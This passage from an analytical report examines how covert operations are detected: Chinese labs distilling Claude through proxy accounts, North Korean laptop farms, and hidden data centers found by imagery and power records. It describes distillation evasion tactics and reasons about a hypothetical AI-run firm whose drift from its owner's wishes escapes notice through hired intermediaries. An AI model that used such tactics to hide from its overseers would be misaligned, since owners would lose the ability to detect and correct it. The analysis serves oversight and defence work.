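The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five:

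| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show who used Claude most intensively. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day during its two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average.

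The two Alibaba counts overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. If both are complete, Alibaba's traffic must have risen steeply after the period in the letter. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the overlap, 122 million remain for the 56 days from June 6 to July 31, or 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter's 45 days. The higher rate is plausible, because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators. Together, the counts put the total from April 22 to July 31 between 151 million and 180 million.

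The account numbers are easier to reconcile. The letter's 25,000 accounts cover more than six weeks, whereas the September figure of just over 3,500 is for the busiest day. Alibaba also replaced accounts as it lost them, quickly moving its traffic to another pool when Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000.

### The seller as witness

Journalists could check Megaspeed's imports against customs records. Claude's usage logs belong to Anthropic, so outsiders have to take its word for the counts.

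Anthropic also has a stake, since it competes with the firms it accuses. It has long supported export controls on chips, and its February post presents distillation as another reason for them. Osmonbekov (2026) connects the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned stock market listing, because investors will want to know whether rivals can copy its models cheaply. She also notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, and Anthropic is asking the government for help.

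Some details make the accusations more credible. Anthropic names the companies, dates the campaigns and admits that some banned users came back within days, which does not help its image. It says that in some cases unnamed industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on the subject in 2026, but both, like Anthropic, compete with the Chinese laboratories. The US government has accused Moonshot of plundering an Anthropic model for its Kimi K3, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, but officials may have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence.

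Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on the June letter. It also did not immediately respond to requests about the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Zhipu did not immediately respond in October either, but the lack of an immediate response is not an admission by either company.

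Even if the counts are right, people could dispute what they show. Fortune (2026) asked in February where standard industry practice begins. Alibaba's staff allegedly also used Claude to help build their internal systems, which breaks Anthropic's access rules but is not distillation. Anthropic does not say clearly whether the 151 million exchanges include this work. An outside auditor could check the counts using a confidential sample of the logs.

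### What gave the accounts away

A single request is weak evidence that the sender is producing training data. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. But when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all exercise the same narrow skill, someone is probably using them to produce training data.

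Anthropic describes several clues of this kind. Most of them have an innocent explanation when they occur alone:

| Clue | What Anthropic noticed | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | Many variations of one request across hundreds of accounts | A company applies one template to all its documents |
| Volume | Massive use concentrated on a few skills, such as coding | A software firm is busy |
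| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic | Several offices run scheduled jobs |
| Payment | Supposedly separate accounts shared payment methods | One employer pays for many staff |
| Network addresses | Addresses matched across accounts | Colleagues share an office connection |
| Request metadata | Details matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Hard to find one |

Request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text, was especially useful for identifying the laboratory behind a group of accounts. Repetition and timing can show that accounts work together, but not who operates them. In DeepSeek's case, metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. The buyers had apparently been careless, like the staff of the Chinese military university who downloaded Cadence's software with their university email addresses.

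For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The totals include only the campaigns that Anthropic found. A laboratory that used separate payment methods, varied its prompts and bought less would be missing from them, and the published figures don't show how many such laboratories there are.

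### Spreading requests over many accounts

A buyer can make each account less conspicuous by using more of them. The average load is

requests per account per day = total requests / (accounts × days)

Dividing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 3,500 accounts gives about 43,000 each, or 470 a day over three months. The true average must be lower, because Alibaba used far more than 3,500 accounts over the whole period. Figures that cover the same days for requests and accounts are more reliable:

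| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, part of June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one episode | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |

The Zhipu row assumes that all the exchanges in question went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic mentions.

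A person who gets help with a few emails could easily send six requests a day, and a programmer whose AI tool sends a new request at each step could send hundreds. Any limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would therefore also stop a large share of honest customers.

Anthropic still identified the 5,380 accounts. Spreading requests across accounts reduces the volume per account, but someone has to open, pay for and operate them all, and anything two accounts share may connect them. Adding accounts also creates more pairs in which a provider might find a common payment method or network address. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* accounts, so 5,380 accounts form about 14.5 million pairs.

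### Resellers and identity checks

The laboratories mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. According to Anthropic, these services open accounts under false identities or use credentials stolen from real customers. They also mix requests from distillers with those of unrelated users. When Anthropic bans one account, the service switches to another.

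These services work much like the Dubai trading companies that received Khan's centrifuge parts, since the customer in the seller's records is not the end user. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. That seems likely if the ownership claim is right, though a reseller might also offer only the American models because its customers cannot buy them elsewhere.

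Some resellers also keep copies of their users' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought such transcripts from data vendors. A laboratory that buys transcripts does not need an Anthropic account. Anthropic's logs contain the original users' requests but no sign of the later sale, so the clues in the table above would not lead to the buyer.

The chain of users can be even longer. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The customers believed they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person's movements were abnormal. Anthropic could see the contents of the request despite the two intermediaries between it and the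 user.

Anthropic requires account holders to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and accounts that fail lose access. In February the company tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which false customers had exploited most. So many customers probably face an identity check only after something looks suspicious. Anthropic set these rules itself, whereas the US government wrote the November 2026 rule that requires chip sellers to ask about a data center's customers.

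An identity check covers the account holder, and a reseller who passes one may still have many unknown customers. Bans can also fail. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell its services, but the operators regained access within days.

### The defenses of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) claims that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, but calls the evidence early. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the measure behind the claim, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted.

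A token is a word or part of a word, and reasoning tokens are the working that a model writes out before it answers. Distillers value this text most because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer. The claimed reduction applies only to this text, so a distiller may still be able to collect ordinary answers in large numbers.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three lines of defense:

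- Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts.
- A two-stage classifier, an AI filter that sorts requests, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning.
- Persistent abusers face bans, usage limits and charges for requests that the filter blocks.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, and has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic. If that is true, the company has given up revenue, which suggests it believes its own warnings.

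Filtering also affects honest customers. Anthropic reports that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. If that rate applies to legitimate requests, the filter could wrongly block up to 1,000 per million, and since September 24 a customer may have to pay for a blocked request.

The 90 to 99 percent figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek points out that there has been no independent audit. More fundamentally, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its count would fall whether distillers had given up or had found a method it does not recognize. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company admits it does not know how long the defenses will keep working.

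Distillers may also go to another provider. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model because the safeguards hindered them. They switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

*Combatting adversarial distillation* describes OpenAI's test of its own defenses, in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2 percent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Because OpenAI ran the attacks itself, none went uncounted. But the test covers only the attacks that OpenAI's system generated. Real distillers can also keep looking for the rare request that works. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried over 12,000 requests, found some that got through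 and based a larger campaign on them.

Researchers outside these companies are more skeptical. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defenses may give a false sense of security.

### A buyer with ordinary needs

Distillers were exposed because they need an enormous number of answers. An AI-run organization that only wants help with its daily business needs far fewer. Suppose the logistics firm from the earlier examples has one Claude account in its own name, through which its AI systems send 2,000 requests a day. That would be 184,000 requests in three months, about 0.1 percent of the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba for May to July. The firm would have one payment method and a stable network address, so there would be no hidden group of accounts to uncover, and if its use doubled, it would look to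 the provider like a growing customer.

The provider has the text of the requests, a record that cloud companies and software sellers often lack. Anthropic has used it to find small users. In May 2026, its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Because the work was planned at a military institute, Anthropic investigated further, then found and banned the researchers' platform.

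In another case, one customer of a reseller spent about an hour drafting a grant application on poxviruses, and the filter did not block it. More than a dozen customers shared the reseller's account and sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to the same proxies used by a group of accounts it had already banned. A small user who bought access directly would not have had that link to banned accounts.

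A biology filter can screen for dangerous topics, but a filter for drift would need information about what the firm's owner wanted, which the requests may not contain. The AI systems might ask Claude to compare warehouse rents or draft a contract with a new supplier, and each request would look like normal office work. Some customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep the text.

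A network of more than 20 dating apps is the closest thing to an AI-run business in Anthropic's September report. A studio based in China used Claude to write messages for over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Other companies' models suggested replies and made pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business.

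Anthropic found the studio and banned its accounts, most of which belonged to reseller networks. A studio in a permitted country could have bought the same access in its own name. It would still have needed real people for live video calls, which Claude could not make. The banned studio recruited gig workers to make them.

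## Remote labor and the North Korean IT workers

A business can buy most office work over a network, without any shipment, as the dating-app studio bought its video calls. In the largest known covert scheme involving remote labor, the seller deceived the buyers. North Korea placed its programmers in jobs at Western companies that did not know whom they were hiring. Although the work was digital, the scheme needed houses full of computers in the United States.

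US sanctions bar American companies from employing North Koreans. North Korea has therefore sent thousands of IT workers abroad, many to China and Russia, to find remote jobs under other people's names. The government keeps an estimated 85 to 90 percent of what they earn.

### Why the workers needed American addresses

Court cases and FBI notices describe roughly the same method:

1. The worker takes the identity of a real American, or rents an account that someone else opened on a freelance platform.
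2. The worker applies for as many jobs as possible, sometimes with an AI-generated résumé or a paid stand-in at the interview.
3. The employer ships a work laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in and connects it to the internet.
4. The worker controls the laptop from abroad through remote-desktop software or a KVM switch, a device that relays the keyboard, video and mouse signals.
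5. The employer pays wages into an account that the helper or a shell company controls, and most of the money goes overseas.

Step 3 is the physical part. Employers often allow only their own laptops onto the company network, and a login from China would look suspicious. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), the workers could not receive employers' hardware, defeat location checks or pass identity verification without a US presence. A home that hosts many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

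The pandemic made all this easier. The US government stopped requiring employers to meet new hires and check their identity documents in person, as a Wall Street Journal reporter explains in *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, an AARP podcast episode about one of the helpers.

### Christina Chapman and the searches that followed

That helper was Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in her house outside Phoenix, Arizona. She helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies, including a car maker and a television network, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized over 90 laptops, with notes that matched each one to a company and a stolen identity. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to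 *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), a release from the IRS, the US tax authority.

The money averages about $55,000 per company, well under a year's pay for most American programmers, so many of the jobs were probably short. Some workers were good enough to keep a job for years, while others lost theirs quickly but still collected some pay.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. The total evidently combines 21 searches that month with eight from October 2024. The number of devices per site has fallen since the Chapman search:

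| Search | Sites | Devices seized | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Three states, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
| 14 states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6 or 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and KVM devices | Under 5 |

Some of these sites were only suspected farms, which pulls the averages down. But the trend fits an FBI warning, reported in Fakti.bg's *FBI*, that organizers now spread laptops over several addresses so that they lose less when agents find one. They have to recruit and pay more people as a result, like a distiller who opens more accounts.

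The eight searches of October 2024 were part of a case against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey. Kejia Wang supervised at least five American helpers, who together hosted hundreds of computers. In April 2026 a judge sentenced the two men to 108 and 92 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Their scheme used at least 80 stolen identities and earned over $5 million from more than 100 companies. Courts sent at least nine American accomplices to prison between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

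The Texas searches led to no arrests of hosts. The FBI warned the hosts that they could face charges if they continued, partly because it wanted to break up the network quickly, according to Volz in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. In a separate Ohio case, made public in October 2026, prosecutors charged 14 people over a scheme that allegedly took about $3 million from some 70 companies.

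The US Treasury estimates that North Korean IT workers earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Earning that much would take about 2,700 workers even if each made $300,000, the most that US officials say individuals have earned in a year. The Chapman, Wang and Ohio schemes together brought in about $25 million over several years, or 3 percent of the estimate for 2024 alone. So either the estimate is much too high or prosecutors have reached only a small part of the trade. Recent detections suggest the second. CrowdStrike found 33 cases in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, and it averaged two new ones a day in September 2026, though it may also have become better at finding them.

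### What gave the workers away

The Chapman investigation began when a company reviewing its hiring noticed discrepancies in a remote worker's addresses and found two LinkedIn profiles, one of which looked superficial. The company complained to the FBI, whose agents used legal process to get records. They found that the company had sent equipment to an address that did not match the employee's, and that many other devices had gone to the same place. FBI agent Joe Hooper told AARP that either a lot of people worked there or "there was a scheme going on".

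Each employer had sent only one or a few laptops, and a single package to a house in Arizona is unremarkable. The pattern appeared once someone looked at the deliveries together, much as Anthropic connected accounts that looked harmless on their own. Chapman had also posted TikTok videos showing the shelves of open laptops.

Moving the laptops created further links. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold false accounts to overseas workers, ran at least three other laptop farms in the United States. One of his customers asked for a laptop to be sent from one of these farms to Chapman's, which connected the two operations, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). 이's *미 법무부, 북한 IT 노동자 사기 연루 14명 기소*, a report for Voice of America's Korean service, describes other cases in which workers falsely told police that laptops had been stolen and had the replacements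 sent to a farm.

Job applications contain smaller clues. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists overlapping résumés, internet phone numbers and mismatches between an applicant's claimed home, identity documents and shipping address. It also says workers have reused phone numbers and email addresses across applications. An employer can check the addresses in its own files, but it would usually need another company's help to find a reused phone number.

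Payroll produced a record that outsiders could check, because employers reported the wages to the IRS and the Social Security Administration under the names of the Americans whose identities the workers had used. According to the 2024 indictment, Chapman's group created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people. Anyone who gets a tax bill for a job they never had knows the record is false. However, the FBI does not say in its account of the Chapman case that a complaint from one of these people started it, and a tax bill can arrive long after the wages have left the country.

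The payments also left records. Chapman received some wages by direct deposit, and she forged payroll checks in the names of the supposed employees. The Wangs used shell companies whose accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. The 29 accounts that the government seized in June 2025 held only tens of thousands of dollars, so bank records could still help investigators trace the money but not recover it.

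### When the AI-run organization is the employer

An AI-run organization that hires people is in a much easier position than a North Korean programmer. It does not have to receive anyone's laptop or pretend to be in Arizona. It needs a way to describe the job, check the result and pay, so the physical evidence that exposed Chapman would mostly be missing. The remaining records depend on how it hires:

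| Way of hiring | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Identity papers, contract, wages and taxes | The firm and the tax authority |
| Contractor | Contract, invoices, bank transfers | The firm, the contractor and their banks |
| Freelance platform | Job posting, messages, files, payments | The platform |
| Staffing agency | The client's order and the agency's payroll | The agency |

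If the logistics firm from the earlier examples grew from 10 employees to 40, the tax authority would get the new employees' names and pay without having to ask, but it would not learn what work they did. Freelancers abroad might not appear in the domestic payroll figures, though the bank would still see transfers to them.

Identity checks in this market mostly concern the worker. US employers must confirm that a new employee may legally work, but the employee doesn't have to find out who controls the employer. Freelance platforms also have a commercial reason to check workers, because clients want to know whom they are paying. A client can often start hiring with an email address and a working payment method.

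Even the checks on workers have been easy to get around. Didenko allegedly managed up to 871 false or borrowed identities, with accounts on three freelance platforms and at three money transmitters. His website also advertised rented credit cards, which a covert client could have used as easily as a covert worker. A court later sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. A registered company run by an AI would not need false or borrowed identities or rented credit cards.

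North Korean IT workers now hire remote workers themselves. According to an FBI notice quoted by Greig (2026) in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, they win jobs at Western companies, then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They hire other people just to send out applications. The freelancers may be doing legitimate programming for a client who has given a false name, country and purpose.

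Some marketplaces that appeared in 2026 are designed for AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. On RentAHuman, an agent can hire people for physical jobs, so no human at the client's end needs to write the job advertisement or choose a candidate.

Sign-ups are poor evidence that AI agents use a marketplace to hire people, because most come from people looking for paid work. Completed and paid jobs would be better evidence, if someone separated the agents acting for a business from the experiments and publicity stunts. None of the North Korean cases involved an agent marketplace, but they are a better guide to how hired people behave when the client is hiding something, because investigators have the messages and payment records.

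### Whether hired people would notice and report

People can notice things that a billing system does not record. A courier sees the building, and a bookkeeper may wonder why an invoice has no matching delivery. In the Ohio case, conspirators overseas told an American helper to register a fake company in Texas, and the helper replied that it looked like money laundering. They also gave instructions to hire an actor for a face-to-face interview and to advertise the role using a stolen credit card. Prosecutors did not charge the helper, so the helper may have cooperated later, but the published account includes no mention of the request leading to a report to the authorities.

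Chapman noticed too, and according to AARP she wrote in an email that she did not want to do the work anymore and "could go to federal prison." But she had been living in a trailer without running water when the offer came, and the job had paid for a house and a trip to Japan. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Volz that the work looks like easy money at first and that helpers are "in too deep" by the time the requests get worse. The FBI says that recruiters seek out people under financial stress and that some helpers have received threats.

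An honest worker may also see too little. Someone who keeps a laptop plugged in for a supposed Ukrainian refugee, or who writes one part of a program, has no reason to suspect North Korea. The Malaysian machinists who made Khan's centrifuge parts were in the same position.

An organization can also hire people to help it get past other checks. Chapman's employer had offered her a job as the face of its North American branch. According to the FBI notice, North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities, and give fingerprints or take urine tests for someone else. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, as saying that a US person, a US address and a front company together make the workers look domestic, and that staffing agencies increasingly vouch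 for them without knowing who they are.

An AI-run firm could lawfully hire a person to represent it in a similar way. A part-time director could sign the cloud contract, join the supplier's video call and show an inspector around. Each supplier would meet a real person with genuine papers, who might know no more about the firm's decisions than the administrator in Speedmatrix's office knew about her company.

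On this evidence, hired people are more likely to help hide an operation than to act as a chokepoint. The complaint that led to Chapman came from a company she had deceived, which had its own records to compare and a clear reason to call the FBI. If an AI-run firm departs from what its owner wants, the one deceived is the owner, who may never meet the people the firm hires. A freelancer who finds a task strange cannot easily tell whether the owner wanted it, and there may be no crime to report.

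The owner could improve the odds by giving workers a way to reach a human outside the systems that assign and pay for their tasks. A temporary worker who phoned to ask why she was photographing a competitor's loading dock would tell the owner something the invoices don't show. This would work better with regular staff than with someone who takes a single job through an app and may never learn the client's real name.

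## Electricity and buildings

An AI-run firm's computing has to happen in some building, on chips that turn electricity into heat. A utility usually sells that electricity, and removing a large amount of heat takes cooling equipment that is hard to keep indoors. An outsider might therefore find a hidden computing site without seeing anyone's customer records, though this depends mostly on how big the site is.

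### From one megawatt to Colossus 2

Each eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers that pass the threshold in the US rule of November 2026 draw about 1 megawatt. Cooling and power losses add to this. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a whole facility draws divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and 1.4 for most others. At a PUE of 1.4, the 95 servers and their overhead would draw nearly 1.4 megawatts at the meter.

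In May 2025, BIS guidance drew exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. A site just under that size could hold about 700 of these servers, or 5,600 chips. Together, the chips would have more than seven times the computing power at which the later rule requires a license.

Newer chips need less electricity to pass the threshold. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and its older H100 at 700, but it takes only 334 B200s to pass the threshold, compared with 758 H100s. If the rest of the server and the network add 74 percent to the chips' power use, as Epoch AI assumes for some hardware, the B200s need about 580 kilowatts and the H100s about 920.

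Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI put its power draw at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, nearly 1,000 times that of the 95 servers. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The biggest sites are becoming easier to see, but a site a thousandth of their size can still matter legally.

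### What shows from above

Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of AI data centers. Its researchers start from news, company announcements and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power:

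1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling and counts the units, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.
2. The number and diameter of the fans give the capacity of each unit, based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. The computing equipment's power is the capacity per unit times the number of units, divided by an allowance for heat from other sources.
4. Multiplying by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole facility.

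At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 211.7 megawatts under the industry's standard conversion.

Most estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the electrical power used for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts implies a range of roughly 70 to 140. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

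Small sites are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection fails as a site shrinks:

| Power | Example | What an observer sees outside |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 MW | 100 H100s | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| About 1 MW | The 95 servers at the threshold | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
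| About 10 MW | Several thousand H100s | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 946 MW | Colossus 2 | A huge building with rows of cooling equipment |

Cooling towers are economical only at sites above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A 10-megawatt computing site could fit in one of the smaller buildings, since it needs only about 2,000 square meters. But the country has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so more than 150,000 of the smaller ones have towers, and an analyst would have to narrow them down by the size and layout of the towers.

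One test supports a detection limit near 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely, and an intelligence agency with better images might find smaller sites.

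Some large sites are also hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.275 kilowatts per chip, someone would have to supply the largest of these with about 128 megawatts, before cooling.

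As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI warns that the catalog is missing many sites under 100 megawatts.

### The turbines in Memphis

A satellite photograph can show a machine but not always whether it is running. Thermal images can show this, as they did for the gas turbines that xAI had installed to generate electricity at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center.

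On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, had xAI's Memphis site photographed from the air. The pictures showed 35 turbines, more than double the number previously disclosed. The mayor of Memphis then said xAI had told him that only 15 were running. A second flight, with a thermal camera, took place on April 24, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat in those images.

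The flight provides strong evidence against the claim about 15 turbines, though it captures only one moment and cannot show how many hours a turbine runs in a month. It also exposed a gap in the local utility's records. The utility said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, but that figure excludes whatever the turbines produced.

The images did not settle whether xAI had broken the law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls the extra turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits, but county officials said temporary turbines did not need a permit. According to the Tri-State Defender, the turbines had operated under a 364-day exemption. In July 2025 the county approved a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a local board later voted 6 to 1 to end an appeal against that permit. Satellite images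 from October showed 12 turbines at the site.

The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 trailer-mounted turbines to power Colossus 2. In late January 2026, journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over them and found 15 running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Public records showed that the company had used 18 of them since at least November. The US Environmental Protection Agency had just repeated that such turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulators classed them as mobile and therefore exempt. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI, as Earthjustice announced in *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

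In both places the observers already knew where to look. Colossus 1 was famous, and residents near the Southaven plant had complained for months about noise and fumes. A site drawing 1 megawatt from the grid would need no turbines.

### Permits, grid connections and bills

Developers of large data centers also file permit applications, often before construction begins. The sites normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough estimate of the site's power demand. The estimate can be far too low at the largest AI sites, where some operators back up only part of the load. Epoch AI can find many permits online in the United States but far fewer in some other countries.

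In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, satellite images from April and August suggest that the structures were still unfinished in late summer. An outsider who relied on the announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

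A request for a grid connection is harder to exaggerate for long, because the utility has to build for it. In Memphis, the utility published a map showing an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Analysts later saw a third substation, similar in size to the second, and inferred that it would add another 150 megawatts, which was consistent with the utility's statement. Counting the site's cooling equipment had given a much wider range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

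Once a site is running, the utility's meter records how much power it draws and when. Offices and shops use less at night, while a busy data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. A convenient measure is

load factor = average power / peak power

and a figure near 1 means that the power hardly varies. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and refrigerated buildings can also have a high load factor. So can cryptocurrency mines, where computers race to solve numerical puzzles in return for digital coins. US officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 each. A steady 10-megawatt load would be noticeable to a utility but would not by itself identify an AI data center.

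The number of candidate sites becomes unmanageable at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A customer that draws 100 kilowatts also resembles millions of ordinary businesses.

If the logistics firm from the earlier examples put 1,000 H100s in its own warehouse, they would draw about 1.3 megawatts, or 1.8 with cooling. The utility would see a large, steady new load and might have to upgrade the connection. A cold store for frozen food could look much the same in the utility's records, and a logistics firm might well build one. The utility would mainly care whether the local grid could handle the load and whether the firm paid its bills.

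### Bitcoin miners as a test

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the best real-world test of whether officials can find hidden computing by its power use. Miners run specialized computers day and night, often in rented shops and houses, and in several countries they have had good reasons to hide.

In Malaysia, the usual offense among illegal cryptocurrency miners is stealing electricity. The energy ministry told Parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal miners at 13,827 premises. In 2021, police in the city of Miri destroyed 1,069 seized mining machines.

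The loss averages about 330,000 ringgit per site. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 730,000 kilowatt-hours, or 84 kilowatts used continuously for a year. So the average site probably used about as much power as eight H100 servers, or less if it ran for longer than a year. Malaysia has evidently found thousands of computing sites far too small for a satellite to pick out.

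It could do so because stolen power leaves a mismatch. A utility can meter the electricity that passes through a neighborhood transformer and compare it with its customers' bills:

unexplained loss = power delivered − power billed − normal losses in the wires

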